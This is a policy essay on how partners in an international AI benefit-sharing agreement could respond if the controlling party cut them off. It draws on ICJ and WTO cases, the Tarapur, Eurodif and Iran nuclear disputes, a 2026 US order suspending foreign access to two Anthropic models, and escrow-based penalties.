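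In April 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting the Contra rebels against its government and for mining its harbours. The United States argued that the court had no authority to hear the case. That November, the court ruled that it did, based on the two states' general acceptance of its jurisdiction and a clause in their 1956 friendship treaty (International Court of Justice, 1986). The United States took no further part in the case and withdrew its general acceptance in 1985.

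The International Court of Justice case *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* went ahead without the United States. In June 1986, more than two years after Nicaragua filed its claim, the court ruled that the United States had violated international law and owed reparation.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. The United States, one of five permanent members with a veto, used its veto against Nicaragua. According to *Nicaragua v. United States*, this prevented Nicaragua from obtaining any compensation. A later Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, withdrew the complaint.

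A partner suing over AI would be in much the same position. A clause in the treaty would settle whether the court could hear the case, but it would not make the United States appear or pay. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto any Security Council measure to enforce a judgment against it. The Netherlands has no veto, so it could not block enforcement of a judgment against it for withholding chip-making machines, although an ally with a veto might.

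### Winning the right to retaliate

The WTO enforces its rulings without the Security Council by authorising the winning state to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, used this system against the United States after American authorities began prosecuting foreign suppliers of online gambling.

The US trade representative's *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007) gives the American account of a case that Antigua brought to the WTO in 2003. The United States had opened its market for "recreational services" in 1994 and was surprised when the WTO ruled that this included gambling. In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the relevant federal laws protected public morals, but the United States could not show that its restrictions on betting on horse races treated foreign and domestic companies equally. In March 2007, another panel found that the United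 States had not fixed the problem.

Antigua then asked to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, more than three times the size of its economy. The figure came from a consultant's estimate of Antigua's lost gambling revenue, according to ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*. In December 2007, an arbitrator allowed it $21 million a year, about 0.6% of the request.

This was permission to withhold trade benefits from the United States up to that value each year. USTR stressed at the time that the WTO does not impose fines. But Antigua imports little that it could block without hurting itself more than the Americans, so the arbitrator let it suspend protection of American intellectual property instead (IP-Watch, 2013). Antigua could, for example, have let a local website sell American films without paying their owners. The WTO's members gave final authorisation in January 2013 (Raja, *DSB authorizes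 Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*).

Antigua has preferred to seek a settlement. IP-Watch (2017) reported that the United States owed about $200 million by Antigua's reckoning and had offered about $2 million. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reports that Antigua's ambassador put the total loss at $315 million in 2018 ($21 million a year for 15 years), and that the country had still received nothing by January 2025. Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*, found no change in August 2026. The United States says that it made repeated offers, that Antigua's demands were extreme, and that WTO rules do not provide for cash payments.

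Antigua had good reasons to hesitate. Every other WTO member still had to protect American intellectual property, so Antigua could not have exported the copies, and USTR warned that the policy would scare away foreign investors. An Antiguan official told local radio in 2025 that the United States "is still our most important trading partner" and that payment might take another generation.

The United States treated larger claimants better. It began formally withdrawing its gambling commitment in 2007 and settled with Canada, the European Union and Japan by keeping other American markets open to them, including warehousing and private research services. A controlling party could do the same with AI, restoring service to the few partners that could hurt it and giving the rest nothing beyond a ruling in their favor.

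States still use this remedy. Kanth (2025), in *EU gains right to retaliate to tune of $13.64 million annually*, describes an award to the European Union in October 2025 over American duties on Spanish olives. The European Union can use such an award to put pressure on the United States because its market matters to American exporters. But final rulings have become harder to get. The United States has blocked the selection of judges for the WTO's Appellate Body 100 times over six years, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A state that loses before a panel can now prevent a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the case.

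The WTO enforces only its own agreements, so an AI treaty would need its own clause allowing an injured party to suspend intellectual property rights. This might give poor partners more leverage over AI companies than it gave Antigua in its gambling dispute with the United States, because AI companies sell valuable software worldwide. But permission to copy a model is of little use to a country that doesn't have the weights.

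### Seizing assets abroad

A partner with a judgment or a plausible claim could try to seize American property within its reach, but state immunity limits what it can take. Courts generally cannot seize property that another state uses for government purposes, such as embassies, warships and central-bank reserves. Property used for ordinary business has less protection, so a court could more easily seize income from a government-owned commercial data centre than from a military one.

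Governments can also freeze assets by order, without going to court. Lawyers disagree about how far immunity applies to these orders, and about whether a countermeasure can go beyond freezing. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze hundreds of billions of dollars in Russian state assets. Some lawyers argue that confiscating the money would be unlawful because a countermeasure should be reversible. Chatham House replies that a countermeasure must be reversible only as far as possible, and that a government could repay confiscated money once Russia complied. It also warns that confiscation could easily become punishment, which international law does not allow as a purpose of countermeasures.

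Freezing Russia's assets worked as well as it did because Russia kept large reserves in the countries that wanted to freeze them. Malawi holds few American assets that it could freeze. A partner that keeps its own savings in American banks also has more to lose than to gain if the two countries freeze each other's assets.

AI companies are easier targets than governments because, as private businesses, they do not have state immunity. If a company had signed a supply contract with an arbitration clause, a partner that won in arbitration could ask courts in most countries to seize the company's property there. Without such a contract, the partner would have to show that the United States was responsible for the company's conduct, because countermeasures may not target private parties for a state's breach. Signing a contract with each company, as the influenza scheme does with manufacturers,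 would help, though a company could reasonably argue that its government had ordered it to stop supplying the partner.

### Penalties aimed at recipients

Technology treaties commonly contain penalties, but most of them protect suppliers. Under Article XII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a country that receives nuclear help and diverts it to weapons can lose the help and have to return the materials and equipment. The Statute has no comparable penalty for a supplier that promises reactor fuel and doesn't deliver it. (Members can suspend any state that persistently violates the Statute, but this is a general power.)

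This asymmetry exists because negotiators feared that recipients would build bombs, and a supplier that withholds fuel doesn't make it easier for anyone to build one. In an AI agreement, however, the supplier's failure to share may restart a dangerous race.

Even the penalties for recipients rely heavily on other bodies. Wasil and colleagues found that the IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, so it reports violations to the Security Council. The chemical weapons organisation, the OPCW, has somewhat more power. Its members suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 for using chemical weapons and obstructing investigators, but Russian vetoes prevented stronger action. The Iran nuclear deal had a "snapback" clause to restore UN sanctions on Iran, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

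Proposed AI treaties mostly follow this pattern. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023, which mainly aim to stop states from developing dangerous models. Under one proposal, an international organisation would certify states that follow its safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues recommend their own treaty, under which national AI safety institutes could call for a pause in developing a risky model, but each state would have to enforce the pause on its own territory. If a US-led project refused to pause, the United States would have to enforce the pause.

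Scholefield and colleagues discuss benefit sharing as a reason to join a treaty, not as a duty that a party could breach. Their review has no section on remedies for states that do not receive their benefits. MacAskill's draft specifies who gets what in more detail than most proposals, but there too, losing good standing penalizes the country receiving the benefits.

An AI treaty could use the same tools against the supplier. A supplier that stopped sharing could lose its certificate, and every certified state would then have to restrict trade with it. This might deter a company that earns much of its revenue abroad, but it would do much less to deter a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Other states might also not dare to restrict trade if their hospitals ran on the supplier's AI.

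### Whether a legal claim is worth having

Most of these remedies require the injured party to have something the violator wants. Suspending the treaty hurts the United States only if it fears a rival programme. Countermeasures and trade retaliation require valuable trade or cooperation to withhold, and seizure requires assets within reach. Enforcement by the Security Council does not depend on the victim's own resources, but it is subject to the veto. Antigua had a ruling, an award and formal permission to retaliate, but it needed American trade more than the United States needed anything from Antigua.

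Defenders of international law usually argue that it works mainly by affecting what other states do. A treaty defines a breach in advance. If the text promises a model no more than six months old and partners receive one that is nine months old, they can agree that the supplier broke the treaty without agreeing on whether its safety reasons are genuine. They can then respond together, and neutral states have an agreed reason to join them. In 2021, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to suspend some of Syria's privileges, which shows that states can at least take this step together even when the violator has a protector on the Security Council, in this case Russia.

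The gambling case is less encouraging. The ruling made the breach clear to everyone, and Canada, the European Union and Japan had claims of their own, but they accepted separate compensation. A shared legal definition of a breach helps states coordinate if they already want to, but the violator can still buy them off one at a time. An AI treaty could make this harder by forbidding separate settlements until the violator had restored service to everyone.

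Law may also help people inside the controlling state who want it to keep its promise. American companies with foreign customers, legislators who voted for the treaty and officials who worry about a renewed race could all cite a ruling against the cut-off, rather than argue only that it was unwise. If Congress had written the partners' access into domestic law, the partners might be able to challenge the cut-off in American courts, whose orders a US administration finds harder to ignore than the ICJ's. The treaty's drafters should probably ask for such a law at the start, while the United States still wants the partners to sign.

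## Four supply cut-offs and what the recipients could do

Antigua won its case against the United States but is still waiting for the money. India, Iran and, in June 2026, the foreign users of two American AI models also lost something valuable that another government controlled. They relied less on courts than Antigua did and more on finding other suppliers, restarting work they had given up, or bargaining, with very uneven results.

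### Tarapur: one supplier by contract

In 1963, the United States agreed to sell India enriched uranium for 30 years to fuel the Tarapur power station, which the American company General Electric was to build north of Bombay. India agreed to run the station only on American fuel and to accept inspections there. It also agreed not to reprocess the used fuel (extract its plutonium) unless both governments were satisfied that inspectors could keep track of the material. India later built reactors that ran on its own natural uranium, but it could not make fuel for Tarapur.

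In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor, not from Tarapur. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. American fuel kept arriving at Tarapur, with delays, until Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978. After a two-year grace period, the act barred exports of reactor fuel to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do.

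Each side held the other responsible. American critics pointed out that India had promised to use the Canadian reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes. India replied that its test was a peaceful explosion, that it had kept all its promises about Tarapur, and that a 1978 American law could not change a 1963 agreement. India had the better argument about the Tarapur contract, since a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, but the American complaint about the test is harder to dismiss.

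The cut-off came slowly. In May 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously rejected two further shipments, and President Carter overruled it. Congress could stop him only if both houses voted against the sale. The House did so by 298 to 98, but the Senate let the sale proceed by 48 to 46. India could see from this that a later request might fail.

India's strongest leverage was the used fuel. India argued that if the United States stopped supplying Tarapur, it would no longer be bound by its own promises, including the one about reprocessing. This gave the United States a reason not to abandon the arrangement. In July 1982, President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi announced that France would take over as supplier and that inspections would continue. France and India signed a contract that November, more than four years after Congress passed the act.

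India still got nearly everything it needed, but not from the United States, which had promised it. Switching to French fuel at Tarapur required American consent because the 1963 agreement allowed only American fuel. The United States consented because it preferred the switch to the risk that India would feel free to extract plutonium.

French deliveries stopped when the 1963 agreement expired in 1993, because by then France also insisted on inspecting all of India's nuclear sites. China supplied Tarapur next, and then Russia. The station kept running because some government was always willing to sell when the others would not. If all the suppliers had applied the same rule at the same time, India would have had no one to buy from.

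### Eurodif: a shareholder without uranium

Iran's position looked stronger than India's because Iran owned part of a uranium enrichment plant. In the mid-1970s, the Shah's government lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion to help build the plant, at Tricastin in southern France. Iran also took over Sweden's former share in Eurodif, the multinational company that owned the plant. It held this share through a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of that company, which gave it an indirect stake of 10% in Eurodif.

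That stake entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output. At full capacity, that share would have fuelled roughly nine large reactors. But the plant was in France, under French law, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from it.

The French side blamed Iran for this. After the 1979 revolution, the new Iranian government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif wanted damages. Iran later revived its nuclear plans and asked for its share of the uranium, but France replied that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that Iran cannot rely on foreign enrichment, although their own government cancelled first.

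Litigation over Iran's loan helped the French side, which already held the money, even though the loan should have given Iran some hold over France. In 1979, Eurodif persuaded a French court to freeze the money that the French atomic energy commission owed Iran. Iran pleaded state immunity, but in 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that immunity need not protect assets that a state had committed to the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim.

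The two governments eventually bargained. France repaid $330 million in November 1986 and the same amount in December 1987. Both payments came within weeks of pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon releasing French hostages, though French governments denied paying for their release. A final agreement in December 1991 brought the total to about $1.6 billion and settled French companies' claims for cancelled contracts. Iran kept its shares but had no right to uranium.

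American prices in 1991 were about two and a half times those of 1975, so the $1 billion Iran lent in 1975 was equivalent to about $2.5 billion in 1991. Allowing for the earlier instalments, Iran got back roughly two-thirds of the real value of its loan, 12 years after it asked for the money. In December 2006, the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which held the shares.

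Eurodif is the closest precedent for the equity that MacAskill's draft treaty offers to outside countries. Iran kept its shares through a revolution and a decade of litigation, so equity can be a durable legal claim. But owning shares did not give Iran access to the plant. Money that arrives 12 years late is still worth something, but access to a 12-year-old AI model would be worth almost nothing.

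Iran also lost less than it might have, because for most of the 1980s it had no working reactor to fuel. A country whose hospitals depended on the project's AI would be much more desperate to settle.

### The Iran nuclear deal: giving up capability first

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up capability early in return for later benefits, like the partners in the US-led project example. By January 2016, it had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The UN, the European Union and the United States then lifted their nuclear sanctions.

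Six governments and the EU made the deal with Iran, but the United States alone could take away most of the benefit. Nearly every large bank needs access to the dollar, so the United States can stop European and Asian companies from trading with Iran by threatening to cut off their banks' access.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions by November. UN inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits, and the United States was the first to stop doing what it had promised. Trump objected mainly that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles, though he also cited Israeli evidence that Iran had lied about earlier weapons research. The United States argued that leaving broke no law because the deal was a political commitment, not a treaty. Iran called the withdrawal a breach.

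Iran tried legal action first. Because the deal did not send disputes to a court, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in July 2018 under a 1955 friendship treaty, much as Nicaragua had relied on a 1956 treaty. In October, the judges unanimously ordered the United States to allow trade in medicines, food and parts for aircraft safety while the case continued. The United States announced the same day that it would end the friendship treaty. The court confirmed in February 2021 that it could hear the case, but by September 2025 it had not ruled on the main claim.

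European governments wanted to save the deal. The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but companies with more business in the United States than in Iran left anyway. In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a clearing house meant to avoid sending money across Iran's border. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter of medicine, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine would pay the Iranian seller of the goods.

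INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies worth about €500,000, before its owners closed it in 2023. The EU's trade with Iran had fallen from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019, so INSTEX replaced about €3 of every €100,000 lost in a year. European governments had sincerely tried to help, but the trade depended on their companies' willingness to risk American penalties, which the governments did not control.

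China was more useful to Iran. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million in 2020, then recovered to around 1.5 million by 2024. Chinese refiners, many of them small companies with little American business to lose, bought nearly all of it at a discount.

Iran could also resume the nuclear work it had stopped, and the deal's text allowed it to treat new sanctions as grounds for doing so. It waited a year, hoping for European relief. From May 2019, it exceeded one limit after another, at first taking a step about every 60 days and offering to reverse each one if the benefits returned. The deal had capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, but Iran reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April, not far short of the roughly 90% that weapons usually need.

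These steps brought the United States back to indirect talks in 2021, but the talks failed. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money move from South Korea to a restricted account in Qatar. Within weeks, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials agreed to stop Iran from using it. Restarting the programme had given Iran something to bargain with, but it also gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

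### How snapback reversed the veto

The deal did contain an automatic penalty. To impose sanctions, the UN Security Council normally needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have vetoed sanctions if Iran cheated. The Council's Resolution 2231 avoided this by making the return of sanctions the default. Once a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

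A country that wanted sanctions could now veto the resolution that would have prevented them. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions, because there was no proposal to impose them that either country could veto.

This penalty, known as snapback, could fall only on Iran. If Iran had used the procedure to complain about the United States and the Council had failed to agree, the sanctions would have returned against Iran. The deal allowed Iran to stop meeting its own commitments, but it provided no automatic penalty for a government that withheld sanctions relief. The penalties in most proposed AI treaties are biased against recipients in the same way.

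The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the other 14 Council members objected that it had given up the right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes and failed without a veto, so the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China did not have the votes to block their return, but they called it unlawful and refused to recognise it, and snapback could not make China stop buying Iranian oil.

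The same procedure could in principle work against a controlling party. A treaty could prepare trade penalties against the United States and suspend them as long as a majority of the partners confirmed that it was providing the AI access. The United States would have to agree to this at the start, when it could still refuse, and the penalties would hurt it only if other states were willing to carry them out.

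### June 2026: nineteen days without two AI models

The Trump administration has not published its framework for the most advanced AI models. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves unclear, among other things, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Those governments learned in June how much the answer could matter to them.

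Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running.

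Close allies lost access along with everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU had spent weeks negotiating for Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June, and the order took it away days later.

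Nobody outside the government had advance notice of the order. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Commerce can tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, which became public only after Bloomberg obtained it four days later.

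The two sides disagreed about whose fault it was. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and cited them in its own defence, but the government has not published any evidence against them.

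Foreign users had very little recourse. Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* cites reports that Washington would not grant the British request, and says talks about a "trusted partner" scheme for the EU had produced no American commitment. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the order within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

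The customer that went to court was Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion may well have depended on Anthropic's models in general, but it had little time to come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable.

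Legion had a reasonable legal argument. Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service that export rules did not cover, and remote users never receive a model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore finds it hard to justify calling such use a "release" of the technology. It also notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. But the 2018 export control law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of American government agencies, so a customer has to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers.

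The models came back eight days after Legion sued, without a ruling in its favour. On 26 June, a letter from Commerce allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter. Chatham House reports that every organisation on the list was American. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

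Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by satisfying its own government, and foreign users had no part in setting the terms. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases, though it also rejects more harmless programming requests than before. It also promised officials earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about misuse. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company fails to meet its commitments or if circumstances change (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

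The government had its own reasons to end the ban quickly. It wanted the world to buy American AI, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole industry. An industry source made the same point to Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), warning that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American systems. Foreign buyers' ability to go elsewhere may therefore have shortened the cut-off, although nobody outside the government can show how much it mattered.

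The order broke no benefit-sharing treaty and may have been an honest response to a security scare, but it shows how fast remote access can end. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and India had several years' warning that its supply was at risk, while users of Fable had no warning. Luckily, the model was only three days old, so few of them could have come to rely on it.

### Looking for a way out of American control

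Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers wanted the EU to secure its own AI in response.

A medium-sized country probably can't realistically build a rival to the best American models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who recommend running foreign models in Britain and negotiating access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. In June, a guarantee from the American government would have been more useful than one from Anthropic, which had to comply.

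Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that open-weight models are a sufficient fallback. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it did so and asked its allies to follow, it would control both the allies' main supply and their fallback.

Another American supplier offers only limited protection for a similar reason. When Fable went offline, customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials approved in July. India's second supplier was useful because it was in France.

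### Did another supplier help more than a court?

| | Tarapur | Eurodif | Iran nuclear deal | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | Reactor fuel for 30 years | Repayment of a loan and a tenth of a plant's output | Relief from sanctions | Commercial access; no treaty |
| **Who held control** | United States | France | United States, through the dollar | United States, through Anthropic |
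| **Reason for the cut-off** | India's test and a new US law | Iran's cancellation, then a contract dispute | US objections to the deal | US security concerns |
| **Who blamed whom** | Each blamed the other | Each blamed the other | Iran blamed the US; the US called the deal defective | The US government and Anthropic blamed each other |
| **What the recipients tried** | Another supplier; threat to reprocess used fuel | Bargaining, amid a hostage crisis | Court, European help, Chinese buyers, its own programme | Lobbying, a lawsuit, other models |
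| **How long it took** | Over four years | 12 years | No settlement in the seven years before snapback | 19 days |
| **What they recovered** | Fuel, from France | About two-thirds of the loan's real value, but no uranium | Some oil sales, at a discount | Fable for everyone; Mythos for Americans first |

No court restored the supply in any of these cases. Another supplier restored it fully for India, and another buyer restored part of it for Iran. Fable's users had other models available throughout. To that extent, the cases support the idea that an outside option is more useful than a lawsuit.

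The evidence that restarting one's own programme works is weaker. The possibility that India might reprocess Tarapur's used fuel was enough to keep the United States negotiating, so India did not have to do it. Iran carried out its threat, which led to talks and then to bombing. The difference may be that the United States could easily avoid what India threatened by letting France sell it fuel, whereas Iran wanted the sanctions relief that the United States had decided to withhold. A partner that restarts an AI programme after a breach could end up in either position. If the controlling party fears the programme enough, it may sabotage the programme instead of restoring access.

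The controlling party's aims may explain the results at least as well as the recipients' actions do. In 1982, the United States wanted a quiet way out of its contract. France wanted normal relations with Iran and the return of its hostages, and in June 2026 the US government wanted to keep selling AI abroad. All three disputes ended in some kind of settlement. By contrast, the United States withdrew from the Iran deal to put pressure on Iran, so Iran's losses were a sign that the policy was working. A project that cuts off its partners to secure a permanent lead would be closer to the US withdrawal from the Iran deal.

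Four cases chosen because they seemed instructive cannot settle the matter. Recipients sued over the cut-off in only two of them, and even if lawsuits restored supply a third of the time, two would both fail 44% of the time. States also tend to sue when they have nothing better to try, as Antigua did, so lawsuits may look ineffective partly because weak states bring them. Three of the cases are about nuclear technology, two involve Iran, and in at least two the supplier could plausibly blame the recipient.

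The largest gap in this evidence is that it leaves out cut-offs that never happened. If a supplier keeps its promise because its customer could easily go elsewhere, there is no dispute to study. A good outside option may therefore help mostly by preventing breaches, an effect that a list of breaches would not show.

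## Making a breach costly: signals, staged steps and deposits

India and Iran had to answer their cut-offs with whatever leverage they had left. Partners in an AI agreement could arrange a penalty for a breach before they give anything up, while the controlling party still wants them to sign. The hard part is finding a penalty that will still matter to the controlling party after AI has made it richer and stronger.

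In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem for a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that expects the United States to trample it may start a war first.

Much of this reasoning also applies to benefit sharing, because in both cases one side acts now and relies on what the other will want to do later. But a promise to share is easier to check, since partners can see whether most payments have arrived, whereas a promise not to trample can seem intact until the day of the attack. A state can also stop sharing without having a decisive advantage, so partners should expect this kind of breach more often. Partners that doubt the promise can refuse to sign and keep their own AI programmes, which would harm them less than going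 to war.

### How power and intentions change

A fine that would hurt the United States today may be trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It also means that a government's conduct while it needs allies is a poor guide to how it will act once it no longer needs them.

The type shift problem is that intentions can change too. In signalling theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Standard models assume that a state's type stays fixed, but voters replace leaders, and a leader who meant to keep a promise may reconsider when breaking it becomes easy. The United States made the Iran nuclear deal under one president and left it under the next. If each presidential election has a one-in-five chance of producing a president who would break an AI agreement, the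 chance that at least one of three elections does is 49%.

Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Suppose the rival would lose *c* by fighting now and *V* by being trampled later. It holds back only if the chance of a change for the worse is no more than *c* ÷ *V*. If it would lose half as much by fighting as by being trampled, it can tolerate a risk of up to 50%.

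The same formula applies to a partner deciding whether to sign a sharing agreement, with *c* as the cost of refusing. Suppose refusing costs the partner $50 billion and being betrayed after signing costs it $1 trillion, both compared with an agreement everyone keeps. The partner should sign only if the chance of betrayal is at most 5%. Partners may therefore refuse an agreement over a risk of betrayal too small to drive a rival to war.

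### Four kinds of costly signal

Game theorists call a bare promise cheap talk, because a dishonest government can make it as easily as an honest one. A costly signal is meant to be more convincing. Patell and Guest follow the political scientist Kai Quek in dividing costly signals into four kinds, illustrated here with examples from benefit sharing.

| Signal | When the promiser pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
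|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, to nothing | A president stakes the country's reputation on continued access |
| **Sunk cost** | At once | No | The project builds a data centre and gives it to the partners |
| **Installment cost** | Later, once or repeatedly | No | The project takes on the data centre's unavoidable maintenance bills |
| **Reducible cost** | At once | Yes, the promiser gets some or all of it back | The project leaves a deposit with a third party |

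A dishonest project can imitate sunk and installment costs, because these costs are the same whether or not a project keeps its promise. Suppose losing the agreement would cost the project $100 billion, because its partners would resume racing. An honest project would pay up to $100 billion in advance to secure the agreement. A project that expected to gain another $300 billion by breaking it would pay up to $400 billion. Any nonrefundable payment large enough to deter the dishonest project would therefore also deter the honest one.

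This matters less for benefit sharing than for a promise not to trample, because the gift can be one of the shared benefits. Partners who receive a data centre at the start benefit from having it, even though the gift doesn't prove that the project is honest.

Tying hands is harder to imitate because only a government that breaks its word suffers the penalty. That penalty is usually damage to its reputation, which Patell and Guest doubt would be enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if the United States seems to gain from it. Foreign governments can punish the United States only in later dealings, and only if it still wants something from them. Some penalty would remain, since even a dominant country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant.

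Domestic institutions could further discourage a breach. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, and appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. They think any one of their near-term measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough. For benefit sharing, Congress could require a vote before anyone cuts off a partner's access.

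In this model, a penalty for breach works if it is at least as large as the gain from breach. Honest and dishonest governments then both keep the promise, so the partners never learn which kind they are dealing with, but they don't need to. A large enough penalty can therefore keep working after a change of government, but the partners must set it for the most aggressive plausible future president rather than the one who signs.

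### Handing over a deposit

In an escrow arrangement, the controlling party deposits assets, such as money, other property or computing power, with an independent third party. It gets them back if it keeps the agreement and forfeits them if it doesn't. Unlike damage to a reputation, this penalty doesn't depend on voters being angry or foreign governments being brave. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like it today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

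One difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit. If the custodian returns it on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a certain level, a dishonest project can wait for its money and break the agreement the next day. Patell and Guest suggest returning it some years after AI reaches that level, which would at least give the other countries a protected period to negotiate or catch up. A sharing agreement would have to let the partners resume their own AI work during those years, or they might be no safer afterwards.

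A project with very powerful AI might also take the deposit back by force. The custodian could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach. The project would then have the harder task of dealing with its partners and the custodian at the same time. Destroying the deposit makes sense for chips but is an odd plan for money. Money is also a weaker deposit if the depositor is the United States, which has power over foreign banks and has used it against Iran.

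Somebody must also decide whether a breach has occurred. A custodian would probably act if the project shut off all access, but it might hesitate to confiscate a large deposit because a model had become slower. If the partners stood to receive the deposit, they would have a reason to exaggerate their complaints. Once the whole deposit is gone, it gives the project no further reason to resume sharing. A custodian could keep some leverage by confiscating part of the deposit for each month that the breach continues.

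The Russian reserves that Western governments froze in 2022 worked rather like an unintended deposit, but the risk of losing them did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Nobody had set the penalty beforehand, so Russia may have underestimated the risk. It may also have thought the war was worth losing the reserves.

### A $500 billion example

Suppose the project deposits $500 billion and believes it would have an 80% chance of losing the money after a breach. A breach would then cost it an expected $400 billion, so the deposit deters any breach that would gain it less. If the project could gain $300 billion by keeping its profits and computing power to itself, breaking the promise would leave it $100 billion worse off on average.

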